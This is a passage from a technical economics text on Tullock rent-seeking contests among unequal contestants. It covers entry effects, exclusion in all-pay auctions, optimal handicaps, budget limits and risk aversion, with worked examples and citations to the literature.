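If the weaker type is 80 percent as effective as the stronger, the formula gives 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so the weaker type spends nothing when there are five or more strong contestants. (With exactly five, the threshold equals its unit cost of 1.25.) A type that is half as effective drops out at two, and one that is 99 percent as effective drops out at about 100. The number of weaker contestants doesn't affect these cutoffs. As strong contestants are added, total effort $Y$ rises towards $V/c_1$, the level at which the strong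 would drop out, and passes the lower level at which the weak drop out.

Hillman and Riley (1989) argued in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* that contenders with low valuations stay out. They thought this accounted for both the small number of active lobbies and their low outlays, and so helped explain the Tullock paradox of low spending on political favours. Cornes and Hartley seem to reach the opposite conclusion in the 2005 journal version of their paper. They write that if the return on the first unit of effort is finite, spending in large contests approaches the whole prize even when contestants differ.

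The disagreement comes down to how many strong contestants there are. Cornes and Hartley make their contests large by adding more contestants of the strongest type, who drive out everyone else and then behave like a large group of equals. The result changes if strong contestants are scarce. Two leaders with a unit cost of 1 spend 50 percent of the prize, even if a thousand rivals with a unit cost of 2 could enter. One leader facing a thousand such rivals wins about half the time, and total spending is only about 75 percent of the prize. Inequality can therefore explain low spending in an industry with one or two dominant firms, although one dominant firm and its rivals still spend most of the prize if enough of those rivals are half as effective. Inequality is a poor explanation where many lobbies are about equally effective.

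### When the first unit of effort is nearly free

Both theorems assume constant returns, meaning that each unit of effort costs a contestant the same as the one before. Their conclusions change when the return on the first unit is unlimited, as in Tullock's formula with $r$ below 1. A small enough effort then brings an expected gain greater than its cost, however large the total effort of the others, so no contestant drops out.

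When $r = 0.5$ and the same two leaders face a third contestant with a unit cost of 10, the third spends about 3.60 dollars and wins almost 8 percent of the time. In the plain raffle it would spend nothing. Together the three spend about 28.50 dollars of the 100. Cornes and Hartley prove that when $r$ is below 1, unequal contestants always spend less in total than equal ones would. Equal contestants would spend $r(n-1)/n$ of the prize, which is a third of it here. The count $n$ includes everyone, because everyone is active.

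Marginal costs that start at zero and rise have the same effect. In *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025), marginal cost is proportional to effort, so a contestant's share shrinks as total effort grows but never reaches zero. There is still exactly one equilibrium when everyone competes, because the falling shares can add up to one at only one level of total effort.

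Cornes and Hartley question the assumption of unlimited returns, which seems to them "to deny the economic fact of scarcity". A lobbyist, for example, cannot get a meeting for a hundredth of a cent. If returns diminish but the first unit of effort has a definite cost, a contestant again stays out when that unit costs $V/Y$ or more. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that $y$ units cost each leader $y + y^2/20$ dollars. The rising cost holds the leaders to about 23 units in total, so a weaker third contestant will enter if its first unit costs less than about 4.30 dollars, rather than less than 2.

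### When a lead counts for more

If $r$ is above 1, the first units of effort achieve little and later ones achieve more, so a contestant must either compete seriously or stay out. The share function then has two values over a range of $Y$. A share of zero and a sizeable positive share are both best replies there, so the total no longer determines who is active.

In a contest among three equal contestants at $r = 1.6$, two can spend fixed amounts while the third stays out. At $r = 1.4$ this is still an equilibrium, with the two spending 35 dollars each, or 70 in total. But there is also an equilibrium in which all three spend fixed amounts of about 31 dollars each, or 93 in total. The model also doesn't determine which of the three stays out when only two are active. Ewerhart (2025), in *On asymmetric equilibria in rent-seeking contests with strictly increasing returns*, studies such asymmetric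 equilibria among equal contestants. His main result gives threshold values for each number $m$ from two to one fewer than the total number of contestants. Cornes and Hartley show that when all contestants share the same $r$ above 1, at most $r/(r-1)$ of them can be active, however many there are. At $r = 1.4$, that means at most three.

Weaker contestants can even keep out a stronger one. With $r = 2$, suppose two contestants with a unit cost of 1.4 are already spending 50 dollars each. A stronger contestant, with a unit cost of 1, would lose about 50 cents if it entered, even at its best level of effort, so it stays out. Cornes and Hartley mention equilibria in which only the least effective type is active, and put no limit on how much weaker it may be. There is a limit, though, because if the two incumbents had a unit cost of 1.5, the stronger contestant could enter and make a profit of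 about 3 dollars.

Some contests have no equilibrium in fixed amounts. Suppose a leader with a unit cost of 1 faces a single rival with a unit cost of 2, and $r = 1.5$. If both met their first-order conditions, each would spend about 29 dollars, but the rival would win only 26 percent of the time and lose about 3 dollars on average. If the rival drops out, the two enter the same loop of leaving and returning that two equal contestants enter only when $r$ exceeds 2. At any $r$ above 1, a large enough gap in strength produces this loop. The contestants then have to randomise, and the share function cannot be used to calculate their spending because it assumes fixed amounts.

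## Theory: what one more rival does, by its strength

In a plain raffle ($r = 1$), a new rival can raise or lower total spending but can never lower total effective effort. The result about effort follows from the share function in the previous section.

### Why effective effort never falls

Suppose a contest is in equilibrium at total effective effort $Y_0$, where the existing contestants' shares add up to one. A newcomer with unit cost $c$ would have a share of $1 - cY/V$ at any total $Y$, or zero if that is negative.

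If $c$ is at or above the participation threshold $V/Y_0$, the newcomer's share at $Y_0$ is zero, so the shares still add up to one there. They add up to one at only one total, so total effort stays at $Y_0$. The newcomer spends nothing, and everyone else spends what they spent before. The same is true for any number of such newcomers.

If $c$ is below the threshold, the newcomer's share at $Y_0$ is positive, so the shares there add up to more than one. Shares fall as $Y$ grows, so the new equilibrium must have a higher total. The newcomer is active in that equilibrium because the old contestants' shares add up to less than one at the higher total.

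By the same argument, entry lowers every active incumbent's chance of winning, because incumbents' shares fall as $Y$ rises. In a raffle each contestant's expected gain is $V p_i^2$, so every active incumbent loses by the entry, however weak the entrant is. A stronger entrant has a larger share at every total, so it raises $Y$ further, but only up to a limit. Two leaders with a unit cost of 1 and a prize of 100 dollars would both drop out if total effort reached 100 units, so no entrant can raise it that far while they compete, even if its own effort costs almost nothing.

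Cornes and Hartley show that the share function still falls steadily under diminishing returns, so the proof carries over, except that the sum that must rise is now that of the $y_i^{\,r}$, which determine the chances of winning, rather than that of the $y_i$. With $r$ above 1 the proof fails, because the total no longer determines who is active. At $r = 1.4$, the 70-dollar and 93-dollar equilibria of three equal contestants both remain when a fourth equal contestant is added and spends nothing, so the theory does not predict a single effect of adding the fourth.

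### Why spending can fall

Take the two leaders again and let an entrant with unit cost $c$ join them, where $c$ is at most 2. Total effective effort is $200/(2+c)$. The entrant wins with probability $(2-c)/(2+c)$ and each leader with probability $c/(2+c)$. Since every contestant spends $100\,p_i(1-p_i)$, total spending is

$$X = 100\left[\frac{2-c}{2+c}\cdot\frac{2c}{2+c} + 2\cdot\frac{c}{2+c}\cdot\frac{2}{2+c}\right] = \frac{200\,c\,(4-c)}{(2+c)^2}$$

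| Entrant's unit cost | Entrant's chance | Entrant spends | Each leader spends | Total spending | Total effective effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.9 | 2.6% | 2.5 | 25.0 | 52.5 | 51.3 |
| 1.5 | 14.3% | 12.2 | 24.5 | 61.2 | 57.1 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 22.2 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 0.4 | 66.7% | 22.2 | 13.9 | 50 | 83.3 |
| 0.2 | 81.8% | 14.9 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 90.9 |

Effective effort rises all the way down the table. Spending rises only until the entrant is as strong as the leaders, then falls. The slope of the spending formula is $1600(1-c)/(2+c)^3$, which is zero at $c = 1$, where spending equals Cornes and Hartley's cap for three active contestants.

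An entrant with a unit cost of 0.2 lowers total spending because it needs only 14.9 dollars to produce 74.4 units of effective effort, and because it discourages the leaders. A leader who kept spending 25 dollars would now win only 23 percent of the time and lose about 2 dollars on average, so both leaders cut back to 8.3 dollars each. Most of the unspent prize value goes to the entrant as expected profit, about 67 dollars.

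With two leaders, then, an entrant must be at least two and a half times as effective as they are before it brings spending below the original 50 dollars. That is a large gap, but it shrinks quickly in a more crowded contest. If $n$ equal leaders have a unit cost of 1, an entrant lowers total spending when its unit cost is below

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{n^2+1}$$

| Equal leaders | Spending before entry | Entrant takes part if its cost is below | Entry lowers spending if its cost is below |
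|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 80 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.11 | 0.89 |

When there are ten equal leaders, a newcomer can raise total spending only slightly, but a stronger newcomer can lower it a lot. If the newcomer's unit cost is half of theirs, total spending falls from 90 dollars to about 70, while effective effort rises from 90 units to about 95. The newcomer raises spending only if its unit cost is within about 11 percent of theirs.

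The peak is at the leaders' own unit cost because the leaders are equal. If the incumbents are instead a strong contestant with a unit cost of 1 and a weak one with a unit cost of 2, they spend 44.4 dollars in total. A strong entrant, also with a unit cost of 1, drives the weak incumbent out, and the remaining two spend 50 dollars. A weak entrant, with a unit cost of 2, leaves all three active, and they spend 56 dollars. So a weak entrant can raise total spending more than a strong one, even though the strong one raises effective effort more (to 50 units rather than 40).

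### When the entrant simply wants the prize more

In these examples the entrant is strong because effort costs it less. A contestant that is equally strong because it values the prize more makes the same effective effort but spends more on that effort.

An entrant who values the prize at 100 dollars and has a unit cost of 0.2 makes the same effective effort, 74.4 units, as one who values it at 500 dollars and has a unit cost of 1. Either entrant wins 82 percent of the time, but the low-cost one spends 14.9 dollars and the high-value one spends 74.4. The leaders face the same effective effort in both cases, so they spend 8.3 dollars each. Total spending is 31.4 dollars with the low-cost entrant and 90.9 with the high-value one.

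When everyone pays one dollar per unit of effort, spending and effective effort are equal, so the proof above covers both. *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (Matros, 2006) uses this setting to study the addition of a player to a contest whose players value the prize differently. Matros finds that rent dissipation increases and each player's chance of winning decreases, while individual spending may rise or fall.

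Individual spending can rise when a rival joins because a contestant's spending in a raffle depends on how close its chance of winning is to one half. Suppose two contestants value the prize at 300 and 100 dollars. The favourite wins three times in four and spends 56.25 dollars, and the other spends 18.75 dollars. If a third contestant joins who values the prize at 90 dollars, the favourite's chance falls to 73 percent, which is closer to one half, and it raises its spending to 59.5 dollars. The chance of the contestant who values the prize at 100 dollars falls from 25 to 18 percent, and it cuts its spending to 14.9 dollars. The newcomer spends 7.4 dollars, and total spending rises from 75 to 81.8 dollars.

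Favourites and underdogs also react in opposite ways when there are only two players. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, finds that a player who comes to value the prize more tries harder, and that the rival responds by trying harder if it is the favourite and easing off if it is the underdog.

Dissipation increases here in the sense that the contestants spend more dollars in total. It is less clear that they waste a larger share of the prize, because the prize no longer has the same value to everyone. Before the entrant who values the prize at 500 dollars arrives, the two leaders spend 50 dollars on a prize worth 100 dollars to either of them. Afterwards the contestants spend 90.9 dollars, but the prize is worth about 427 dollars on average to its winner, since the entrant usually wins. Spending as a share of the prize's average value to its winner therefore falls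 from 50 percent to about 21 percent.

### Keeping out the strongest bidder

In an all-pay auction, where the highest effort wins for certain, adding a strong rival can reduce total effort even if the rival is strong because it values the prize more. This follows from the *exclusion principle* in *Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993). The paper treats campaign contributions as bids that nobody gets back, since a politician who refunded the losers would be openly selling favours. It shows that a politician who wants the largest total contributions may do best to exclude some lobbyists, particularly those who value the favour most.

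*Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) sets out the equilibrium when all valuations differ, in which only the two contestants with the highest valuations bid. If three contestants value the prize at 300, 100 and 90 dollars, the one at 90 doesn't bid. The contestant at 100 never bids above 100, since nobody will pay more than the prize is worth to them, so the favourite has no reason to bid above 100 either.

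- The favourite picks a bid between 0 and 100 dollars, with every amount equally likely, and so bids 50 on average.
- The contestant at 100 bids nothing two thirds of the time. Otherwise it also picks a bid evenly between 0 and 100, which comes to 16.7 on average.
- The contestant at 90 never bids.

The expected total is 66.7 dollars. In general it is $(v_1+v_2)\,v_2/(2v_1)$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest valuations. If the politician bars the favourite, the remaining contestants, who value the prize at 100 and 90 dollars, are nearly evenly matched. The stronger bids 45 dollars on average and the weaker 40.5, because the weaker now stays out only a tenth of the time. The total rises 28 percent, to 85.5 dollars. Barring the favourite raises the total whenever the favourite values the prize at more than about 141 dollars.

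Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that excluding the favourite does not raise total spending in a raffle, whereas it can in an all-pay auction. In the raffle, the same three contestants spend 81.8 dollars in total, and barring the favourite lowers this to 47.4.

| Contestants' valuations | Total spending in the raffle | Expected total in the all-pay auction |
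|---|---|---|
| 300, 100 and 90 | 81.8 | 66.7 |
| 300 and 100 | 75 | 66.7 |
| 100 and 90 | 47.4 | 85.5 |

The proof at the start of this section explains Fang's result. Taking away any active contestant removes a positive share, so total effort must fall for the remaining shares to add up to one. An all-pay auction has no such guarantee, because a modest bid against a much keener rival is likely to buy nothing. A modest number of raffle tickets always buys some chance, so underdogs give up less readily. Mealem and Nitzan give much the same explanation in *Contest effort*, where they say that the gap between valuations largely determines how intense an all-pay auction is but affects a raffle less. They credit Fang with finding that a raffle between two contestants draws out more than an auction when one values the prize more than $1+\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.4, times as much as the other. The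 pair at 300 and 100 are past that point, so the raffle collects 75 dollars from them and the auction only 66.7.

How much exclusion matters in a Tullock contest depends on $r$. Mealem and Nitzan cite a proof by José Alcalde and Matthias Dahm that for any $r \geq 2$ the contest has an equilibrium equivalent to that of the all-pay auction. A dominant entrant can therefore lower total effort even when the contest is not perfectly decisive.

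Gale and Stegeman object that the exclusion principle depends on a rule the politician need not adopt. The politician can handicap the favourite instead of barring it, by announcing that it wins only if it beats every other bid by some margin. The margin must be smaller than the gap between the two highest valuations, which is 200 dollars in this example. The underdogs bid as before and the favourite adds the margin to its bid, so everyone's chances stay the same and the politician also collects the margin. With a margin just under 200 dollars, the expected total is close to 266.7 dollars, more than three times what exclusion brings in. Gale and Stegeman prove that under the best rule of this kind, barring the favourite never raises the expected total, though barring the middle bidder can. In the example, keeping only the contestants with valuations of 300 and 90 dollars would bring the total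 to about 268.5 dollars.

Their objection is strong when someone sets the rules and wants a large total. It has little force for a rivalry with no organiser, or for an observer who counts the bids as waste. Such an observer would want the 300-dollar bidder to join an all-pay auction, because that bidder's entry cuts the expected total by 18.8 dollars.

Fang's result is also limited to contestants who differ in their valuations, which matters when comparing it with the earlier table. Suppose the three contestants all value the prize at 100 dollars but have unit costs of 1/3, 1 and 1.11. Their effective effort in the raffle is still 81.8 units, and removing the strongest still lowers it to 47.4. But they spend 43 dollars in total, and removing the strongest raises this to 49.9. A raffle can therefore use up more resources without its strongest contestant, provided that contestant was strong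 because its unit cost was low.

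## Theory: making contestants more equal

A new contestant changes both the number of rivals and the gaps between them. To see what the gaps do by themselves, keep the same contestants and change only how far apart they are. In a plain raffle ($r = 1$) between two contestants with unit costs of 1 and $c$, total spending and total effective effort are

$$X = \frac{2c\,V}{(1+c)^2}, \qquad Y = \frac{V}{1+c}$$

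For a prize of 100 dollars:

| Weaker contestant's unit cost | Stronger contestant's chance | Each spends | Total spending | Total effective effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 18.75 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 22.2 | 44.4 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 50 | 50 |

Economists call the fall in spending as the gap widens the *discouragement effect*. March and Sahm (2016) explain in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* that the weaker contestant cuts back because its effort does less to improve its chance of winning, and the stronger one cuts back because it can keep the same chance with less effort. If the contestants with unit costs of 1 and 3 each spent 25 dollars, as equals would, the last dollar would bring either of them only 75 cents, so both cut back to 18.75 dollars.

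The gap closes down the table because the weaker contestant gets stronger, but it would also close if the stronger one got weaker. If both had a unit cost of 3, they would spend 50 dollars instead of 37.5 but produce only 16.7 units of effective effort instead of 25. With two contestants, total spending depends only on the ratio of their unit costs, and total effective effort depends only on the sum. Making the contestants more equal therefore always raises spending, but it raises effective effort only if it lowers the sum of their unit costs.

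Lower spending does not always mean a smaller loss to society. When contestants differ in how much they value the prize, it may go to the one who values it less, and Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, count this as a second cost. Suppose the prize is worth 100 dollars to one contestant and 75 to the other, and each pays a dollar per unit of effort. They spend 42.9 dollars in total, against 50 for two contestants who both value it at 100. But 43 percent of the time the prize is worth 25 dollars less to the winner than to the loser, which costs another 10.7 dollars on average. The combined loss is 53.6 dollars, more than in the equal contest. (If the winner could sell the prize to the loser, the second cost would disappear, though the chance of a resale would also change how much each spends.)

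Some evidence suggests that a gap in ability discourages only the weaker player. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, studied 4,776 professional darts matches, in which a random draw pairs stronger players with weaker ones. As the gap in ability widened, the weaker player performed worse and the stronger one slightly better. Better performance need not mean more effort, because a favourite may simply throw better when relaxed. But March and Sahm also found that only the weaker side spent less in a laboratory raffle. They suggest that favourites feel they deserve to win and would be more disappointed to lose, so the prize is in effect worth more to them.

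### Three or more contestants

In a raffle with three or more active contestants, stronger contestants spend more than weaker ones. Each contestant spends $V p_i(1-p_i)$, which is larger for the stronger of any two contestants because their chances of winning add up to less than one. The two contestants in the first table spend the same amount because their chances add up to exactly one. *Player strength and effort in contests* finds more generally that stronger contestants make more effort when the winner takes everything.

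The total effective effort of $m$ active contestants is $(m-1)V$ divided by the sum of their unit costs, so it does not matter how that sum is divided among them. In the table below, the three unit costs always add up to 3:

| Unit costs | Active contestants | Total spending | Total effective effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 0.8, 1, 1.2 | 3 | 63.1 | 66.7 |
| 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 2 | 44.4 | 66.7 |
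| 0.4, 0.8, 1.8 | 2 | 44.4 | 83.3 |

In the second row, the strongest contestant's effort rises from 22.2 units to 31.1 and the weakest's falls from 22.2 to 13.3, so total effort is unchanged. Spending falls because more of the effort now comes from the contestant who produces it most cheaply.

In the last row, the gaps are wide enough that the weakest contestant stays out, because its unit cost of 1.8 is above the participation threshold of 1.2 set by the other two. Its high cost therefore no longer counts in the sum, and effective effort is a quarter higher than among equals, although spending is a third lower.

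The effect of making contestants more equal also depends on whether their average effectiveness (units of effort per dollar) or their average unit cost is held fixed. Suppose three contestants have effectiveness of 0.8, 1 and 1.2, compared with three equal contestants who each have effectiveness of 1. The average effectiveness is the same, but the unequal contestants' unit costs are 1.25, 1 and 0.83, which add up to slightly more than 3, so total effective effort is 64.9 instead of 66.7. Whether more equal contestants try harder depends on what is held fixed, who stays active, and whether "trying" means spending or effective effort.

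### When a gap raises effort

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, examine this problem in many two-contestant models. They separate models in which only the contestants' relative strength matters from those in which absolute strength matters too. A two-contestant raffle belongs to the first group if effort is measured as spending, and to the second if it is measured as effective effort. When only relative strength matters, widening the gap in strength typically changes total effort in a consistent direction, and in the raffle it always lowers spending.

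When absolute strength matters, they prove that total effort depends on some kind of average of the two strengths. A wider gap can then raise or lower effort, depending on which average stays constant. Two equal contestants with a unit cost of 1 produce 50 units for a 100-dollar prize. There are several ways to pull them apart:

- Unit costs of 0.8 and 1.2 have the same average as before, and total effective effort stays at 50.
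- Effectiveness of 1.25 and 0.75 has the same average as before, and the total falls to 46.9.
- Unit costs of 0.6 and 1.28 have the same average square as before, and the total rises to 53.2.

Drugov and Ryvkin also give an example in which a gap in strength raises total effort even though only relative strength matters. Each contestant's result is its effort plus some luck, and the better result wins. Luck is spread evenly over a range, and effort costs half its own square. An advantage of $\tau$ multiplies the effect of the stronger contestant's effort by $\tau$ and divides the effect of the weaker one's by $\tau$. Total effort is $\tau + 1/\tau$, which is lowest when the two are equal. With the example's prize and range of luck, the weaker contestant would lose money on average, so it would do better to drop out. If the range of luck is doubled, both take part, and total effort rises from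 1 when they are equal to 1.025 when $\tau$ is 1.25. Unlike in the raffle, an extra unit of effort adds as much to the chance of winning in a lopsided contest as in a close one.

They conclude that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical foundation in contests where everyone moves once, and that it cannot by itself justify policies to make contestants more equal. They add that there may be other good reasons for such policies, and that the models that predict discouragement may be the realistic ones. Their criticism is strongest against claims about effective effort. In a two-contestant raffle with constant unit costs, a wider gap between the contestants still lowers spending.

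The shape of the cost curve also matters. Ryvkin (2013), in *Heterogeneity of Players and Aggregate Effort in Contests*, considers contests in which each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Spreading out contestants' abilities while keeping their average the same raises total effort if costs are not too steep and lowers it if they are steep enough.

A raffle with very many contestants shows how this can happen. Suppose that $y$ units of effort cost $y^{g}/a$ dollars, where $a$ is a contestant's effectiveness. When every contestant has only a small chance of winning, each one's effort is proportional to $a^{1/(g-1)}$. If $g$ is 1.5, effort is proportional to the square of effectiveness, so making contestants less equal raises the effort of the strong more than it lowers the effort of the weak. If half the contestants have an effectiveness of 0.5 and half have 1.5, total effort is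 about 8 percent higher than if they all had 1. If $g$ is 3, effort is proportional to the square root of effectiveness, and the same spread lowers the total by about 2 percent.

### Handicapping the strong

An organiser can make a contest more equal without changing anyone's ability by giving extra weight to some contestants' efforts when calculating their chances of winning. Governments do this when they favour small firms in procurement, and colleges do it when they award bonus points to minority applicants. Which weights produce the most effort?

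Fu and Wu (2020), in *On the optimal design of biased contests*, simplify the question by letting the organiser choose the contestants' chances of winning directly. This works because some set of weights will produce any chances the organiser wants. Weighting a contestant's effort multiplies the value of all its raffle tickets alike, so a contestant with a given chance still spends $V p_i(1-p_i)$ and total effective effort, before weighting, is

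$$Y = V\sum_i \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{c_i}$$

An organiser who wants the contestants to spend as much as possible, such as a politician collecting contributions, can ignore the $c_i$ and should give everybody the same chance of winning. Total spending then reaches its maximum, which is $(n-1)/n$ of the prize for $n$ contestants. For an organiser who wants effective effort, the best policy depends on the number of contestants.

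With two contestants, $p_i(1-p_i)$ is the same for both and is largest when each wins half the time, so full levelling is best. If their unit costs are 1 and 3, the organiser should count each unit of the weaker contestant's effort as three. Each then spends 25 dollars, and together they produce 33.3 units of effort instead of 25. According to Deng, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests*, full levelling remains best when the two contestants do not know what the prize is worth, provided both have the same information about it.

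With three or more, full levelling goes too far. Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2009), in *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2013, solve for the best weights in a raffle. If $k$ contestants are active, the best chances are

$$p_i = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \frac{(k-2)\,c_i}{c_1 + \dots + c_k}\right]$$

Take three contestants with unit costs of 1, 2 and 3, and a prize of 100 dollars:

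| Rule | Chances of winning | Total spending | Total effective effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 67%, 33%, 0% | 44.4 | 33.3 |
| First two levelled, third barred | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50 | 37.5 |
| All three levelled | 33% each | 66.7 | 40.7 |
| Best handicap | 42%, 33%, 25% | 65.3 | 41.7 |

With three contestants, full levelling does not maximise total effort. If all three have equal chances and one percentage point moves from the weakest to the strongest, the strongest spends about 33 cents more and the weakest about 33 cents less. Total effort rises because the strongest gets three times as much effort from each dollar. With two contestants at 50 percent each, the same shift barely changes what either spends, so there is nothing to gain. The best rule for three still favours the weak, but less than full levelling does. It weights the efforts of the strongest, middle and weakest contestants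 in the ratio 1 to 1.75 to 2.33, compared with 1 to 2 to 3 under full levelling.

In this example, half of the gain over the contest with no handicap comes from levelling the first two contestants and half from bringing in the third. Levelling all three produces only one unit less effort than choosing the best weights.

### How many to keep active

Franke and colleagues prove that the best handicap keeps at least three contestants active whenever there are three or more. Fu and Wu show why by starting with two contestants who have equal chances of winning and giving a third a very small chance. If the three have unit costs of 1, 2 and 3 dollars, and the third gets a 2 percent chance, the other two each see their chance fall from 50 to 49 percent and spend only a cent less. The third spends 1.96 dollars, so total effort rises from 37.5 to about 38.1 units.

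The same reasoning rules out a dominant contestant. A contestant with a 60 percent chance of winning spends as much as it would with a 40 percent chance, so the organiser can cut its chance to 40 percent and use the other 20 percentage points to motivate somebody else. With three or more contestants, each should win less than half the time.

To find who should be active, the organiser can add contestants in order of unit cost, starting with the lowest, for as long as each newcomer's unit cost is below

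$$\frac{c_1 + \dots + c_k}{k-2}$$

where the sum includes the newcomer. Without a handicap, the denominator is $k-1$, so the best handicap makes room for weaker contestants. Franke and colleagues only conjectured this rule, after numerical tests with up to 25 contestants, but Fu and Wu's later solution follows it. With seven contestants whose unit costs run from 1 to 7, only two would be active without a handicap, and they would produce 33.3 units. The best handicap keeps four active and raises the total to 42.1. If the unit costs are the squares of those numbers, from 1 to 49, it keeps only three.

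The organiser in this model always excludes the weakest contestants first, whereas in an all-pay auction it may be better to exclude the strongest. If the organiser cares only about the winner's effort, as a firm may when it will use only one entry from a design competition, it should keep only the two strongest contestants and leave the better one as the favourite. With unit costs of 1 and 2, the organiser should design the contest so that the stronger contestant wins about 58 percent of the time.

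### Weights, head starts and luck

An organiser can also help a weak contestant with a *head start*, which is effective effort credited to it without any actual effort. Fu and Wu prove that, in contests without increasing returns to effort, an organiser who wants effort can always do at least as well with weights alone. It can replace the head start with a weight that gives the contestant the same chance of winning, which the contestant then has to earn through effort. A head start may still be better than none. In the darts matches Brox and Goller studied, a built-in advantage helped the weaker player without making the stronger one perform worse.

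The best weights also depend on the decisiveness $r$, and they can favour the strong when $r$ is low. With constant unit costs and $r$ of 1 or less, the chances of winning that maximise total effort do not depend on $r$, so the three contestants with unit costs of 1, 2 and 3 should still win about 42, 33 and 25 percent of the time. At $r = 0.2$, effort matters so little that with equal weights the strongest would win only 38 percent of the time and the weakest 30 percent. This is more level than the organiser wants, so the strongest contestant should get the largest weight. In an example with ten contestants, Fu and Wu find that the best weights favour the weak at $r = 1$ and the strong at $r = 0.4$, while at $r = 0.9$ the seventh strongest gets the largest weight. They also construct a contest with a different success function in which the strongest contestant should be the least likely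 to win.

All of these rules require the organiser to know every contestant's unit cost. They also assume that contestants cannot pretend to be weak to get a better weight, though real contestants would be tempted to.

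## Theory: budgets, risk aversion and uncertainty about rivals

So far, contestants have had unlimited budgets, been risk neutral, and known exactly whom they faced. Dropping these assumptions usually lowers total spending, with overconfidence as the main exception, and changes how much an extra rival adds to it.

### Limited budgets

Suppose $n$ equal contestants in a plain raffle have $b$ dollars each. Without a limit, each would spend $(n-1)V/n^2$. If $b$ is smaller than that, suppose that everyone spends the whole budget. One more dollar would then raise a contestant's expected winnings by

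$$V\,\frac{(n-1)\,b}{(nb)^2} = \frac{(n-1)V}{n^2\,b}$$

When $n$ contestants compete for a prize $V$ and each spends a full budget of $b$, one more dollar would raise a contestant's expected winnings by about $(n-1)V/(n^2b)$ dollars. This is more than a dollar exactly when $b$ is below $(n-1)V/n^2$, so each contestant spends the smaller of $b$ and $(n-1)V/n^2$. The equilibrium is unique because a contestant's share of total effort $Y$ is the smaller of $1-Y/V$ and $b/Y$. Both fall as $Y$ grows, so the shares add up to one at only one value of $Y$.

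For a prize of 100 dollars and budgets of 15:

| Contestants | Each would like to spend | Each spends | Total with budgets | Total without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 15 | 45 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| 5 | 16 | 15 | 75 | 80 |
| 6 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

Budgets lower total effort, but they can increase the amount each entrant adds to it. The fourth contestant adds 15 dollars instead of 8.3, and the fifth adds 15 instead of 5. Without budgets, incumbents offset part of an entrant's spending by cutting their own. Here they want to spend more than their budgets allow, so they keep spending their full budgets until the sixth contestant enters.

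Tight budgets also allow weaker rivals to compete. Two leaders with a unit cost of 1 and budgets of 15 dollars each together produce 30 units of effort instead of 50, which raises the participation threshold from 2 to 3.33. A newcomer with a unit cost of 2.5 would stay out if the leaders had ample money, but against these leaders it spends 11.6 dollars, raising total spending from 30 to 41.6 dollars.

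Budget limits can also reverse the effect of decisiveness, so that a lower exponent $r$ dissipates more of the prize. Che and Gale (1997) show this in *Rent dissipation when rent seekers are budget constrained*. They treat $r$ as a feature of a country's political culture, or as something a politician chooses, so rent seekers may spend more where politicians sell favours less openly and money counts for less.

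In an extreme example, two contestants compete for a 100-dollar prize, one with ample money and the other with only 4 dollars. In a raffle, the rich contestant's best reply to 4 dollars is 16, so they spend 20 in total. In an all-pay auction, the rich contestant can win for certain by bidding a cent over 4, which guarantees a profit of about 96 dollars. The poor contestant bids nothing 96 percent of the time, and the expected total is only 4 dollars. If both had ample money, the expected total would be 100 dollars in the auction and 50 in the raffle. If the rich contestant faces four rivals with 4 dollars each, the raffle total rises to 40 dollars, while the expected auction total is still 4.

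This reversal occurs only when budgets are unequal. Two contestants with 15 dollars each spend it all under either rule, since even in the auction a bid of 15 dollars gives each a 50% chance of winning 100 dollars.

Che and Gale also find that part of the prize remains undissipated even with free entry. They warn that spending can understate dissipation when contestants have to borrow. For example, a contestant that uses up 2 dollars raising the 15 it spends dissipates 17 dollars in total.

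### Risk aversion

A risk-averse contestant prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payout. Economists describe this with a utility function $u$, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The simplest version has *constant absolute risk aversion*: $u(z) = (1-e^{-az})/a$, where $a$ measures the strength of the aversion and does not depend on wealth. With $a = 0.01$ per dollar, a 50% chance of winning 100 dollars is worth 38 dollars to the contestant instead of 50. With $a = 0.02$, it is worth 28.

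In a very large raffle, each contestant spends a tiny amount $x$ and wins with a tiny probability $x/X$. That chance is worth $(x/X)\,[u(V)-u(0)]$ in utility, and the spending costs $x\,u'(0)$. Contestants stop adding tickets when the two are equal, which gives

$$X = \frac{u(V)-u(0)}{u'(0)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{X}{V} = \frac{1-e^{-aV}}{aV}$$

*Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests* (Cornes and Hartley, 2008) proves the limit in the first expression for any risk-averse utility function when the first unit of effort has a finite return. The second expression applies this limit to constant absolute risk aversion, where the dissipation share is 63 percent when $aV = 1$ and 43 percent when $aV = 2$.

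The share dissipated now depends on the size of the prize. With $a = 0.01$, a prize of 100 dollars attracts about 63 dollars of spending and a prize of 200 dollars attracts about 86. Spending never exceeds 100 dollars, however large the prize. When $aV = 0.1$, contestants dissipate 95 percent of the prize, so risk aversion matters little when the stakes are small.

With $n$ equal contestants, the same utility function gives a dissipation share of

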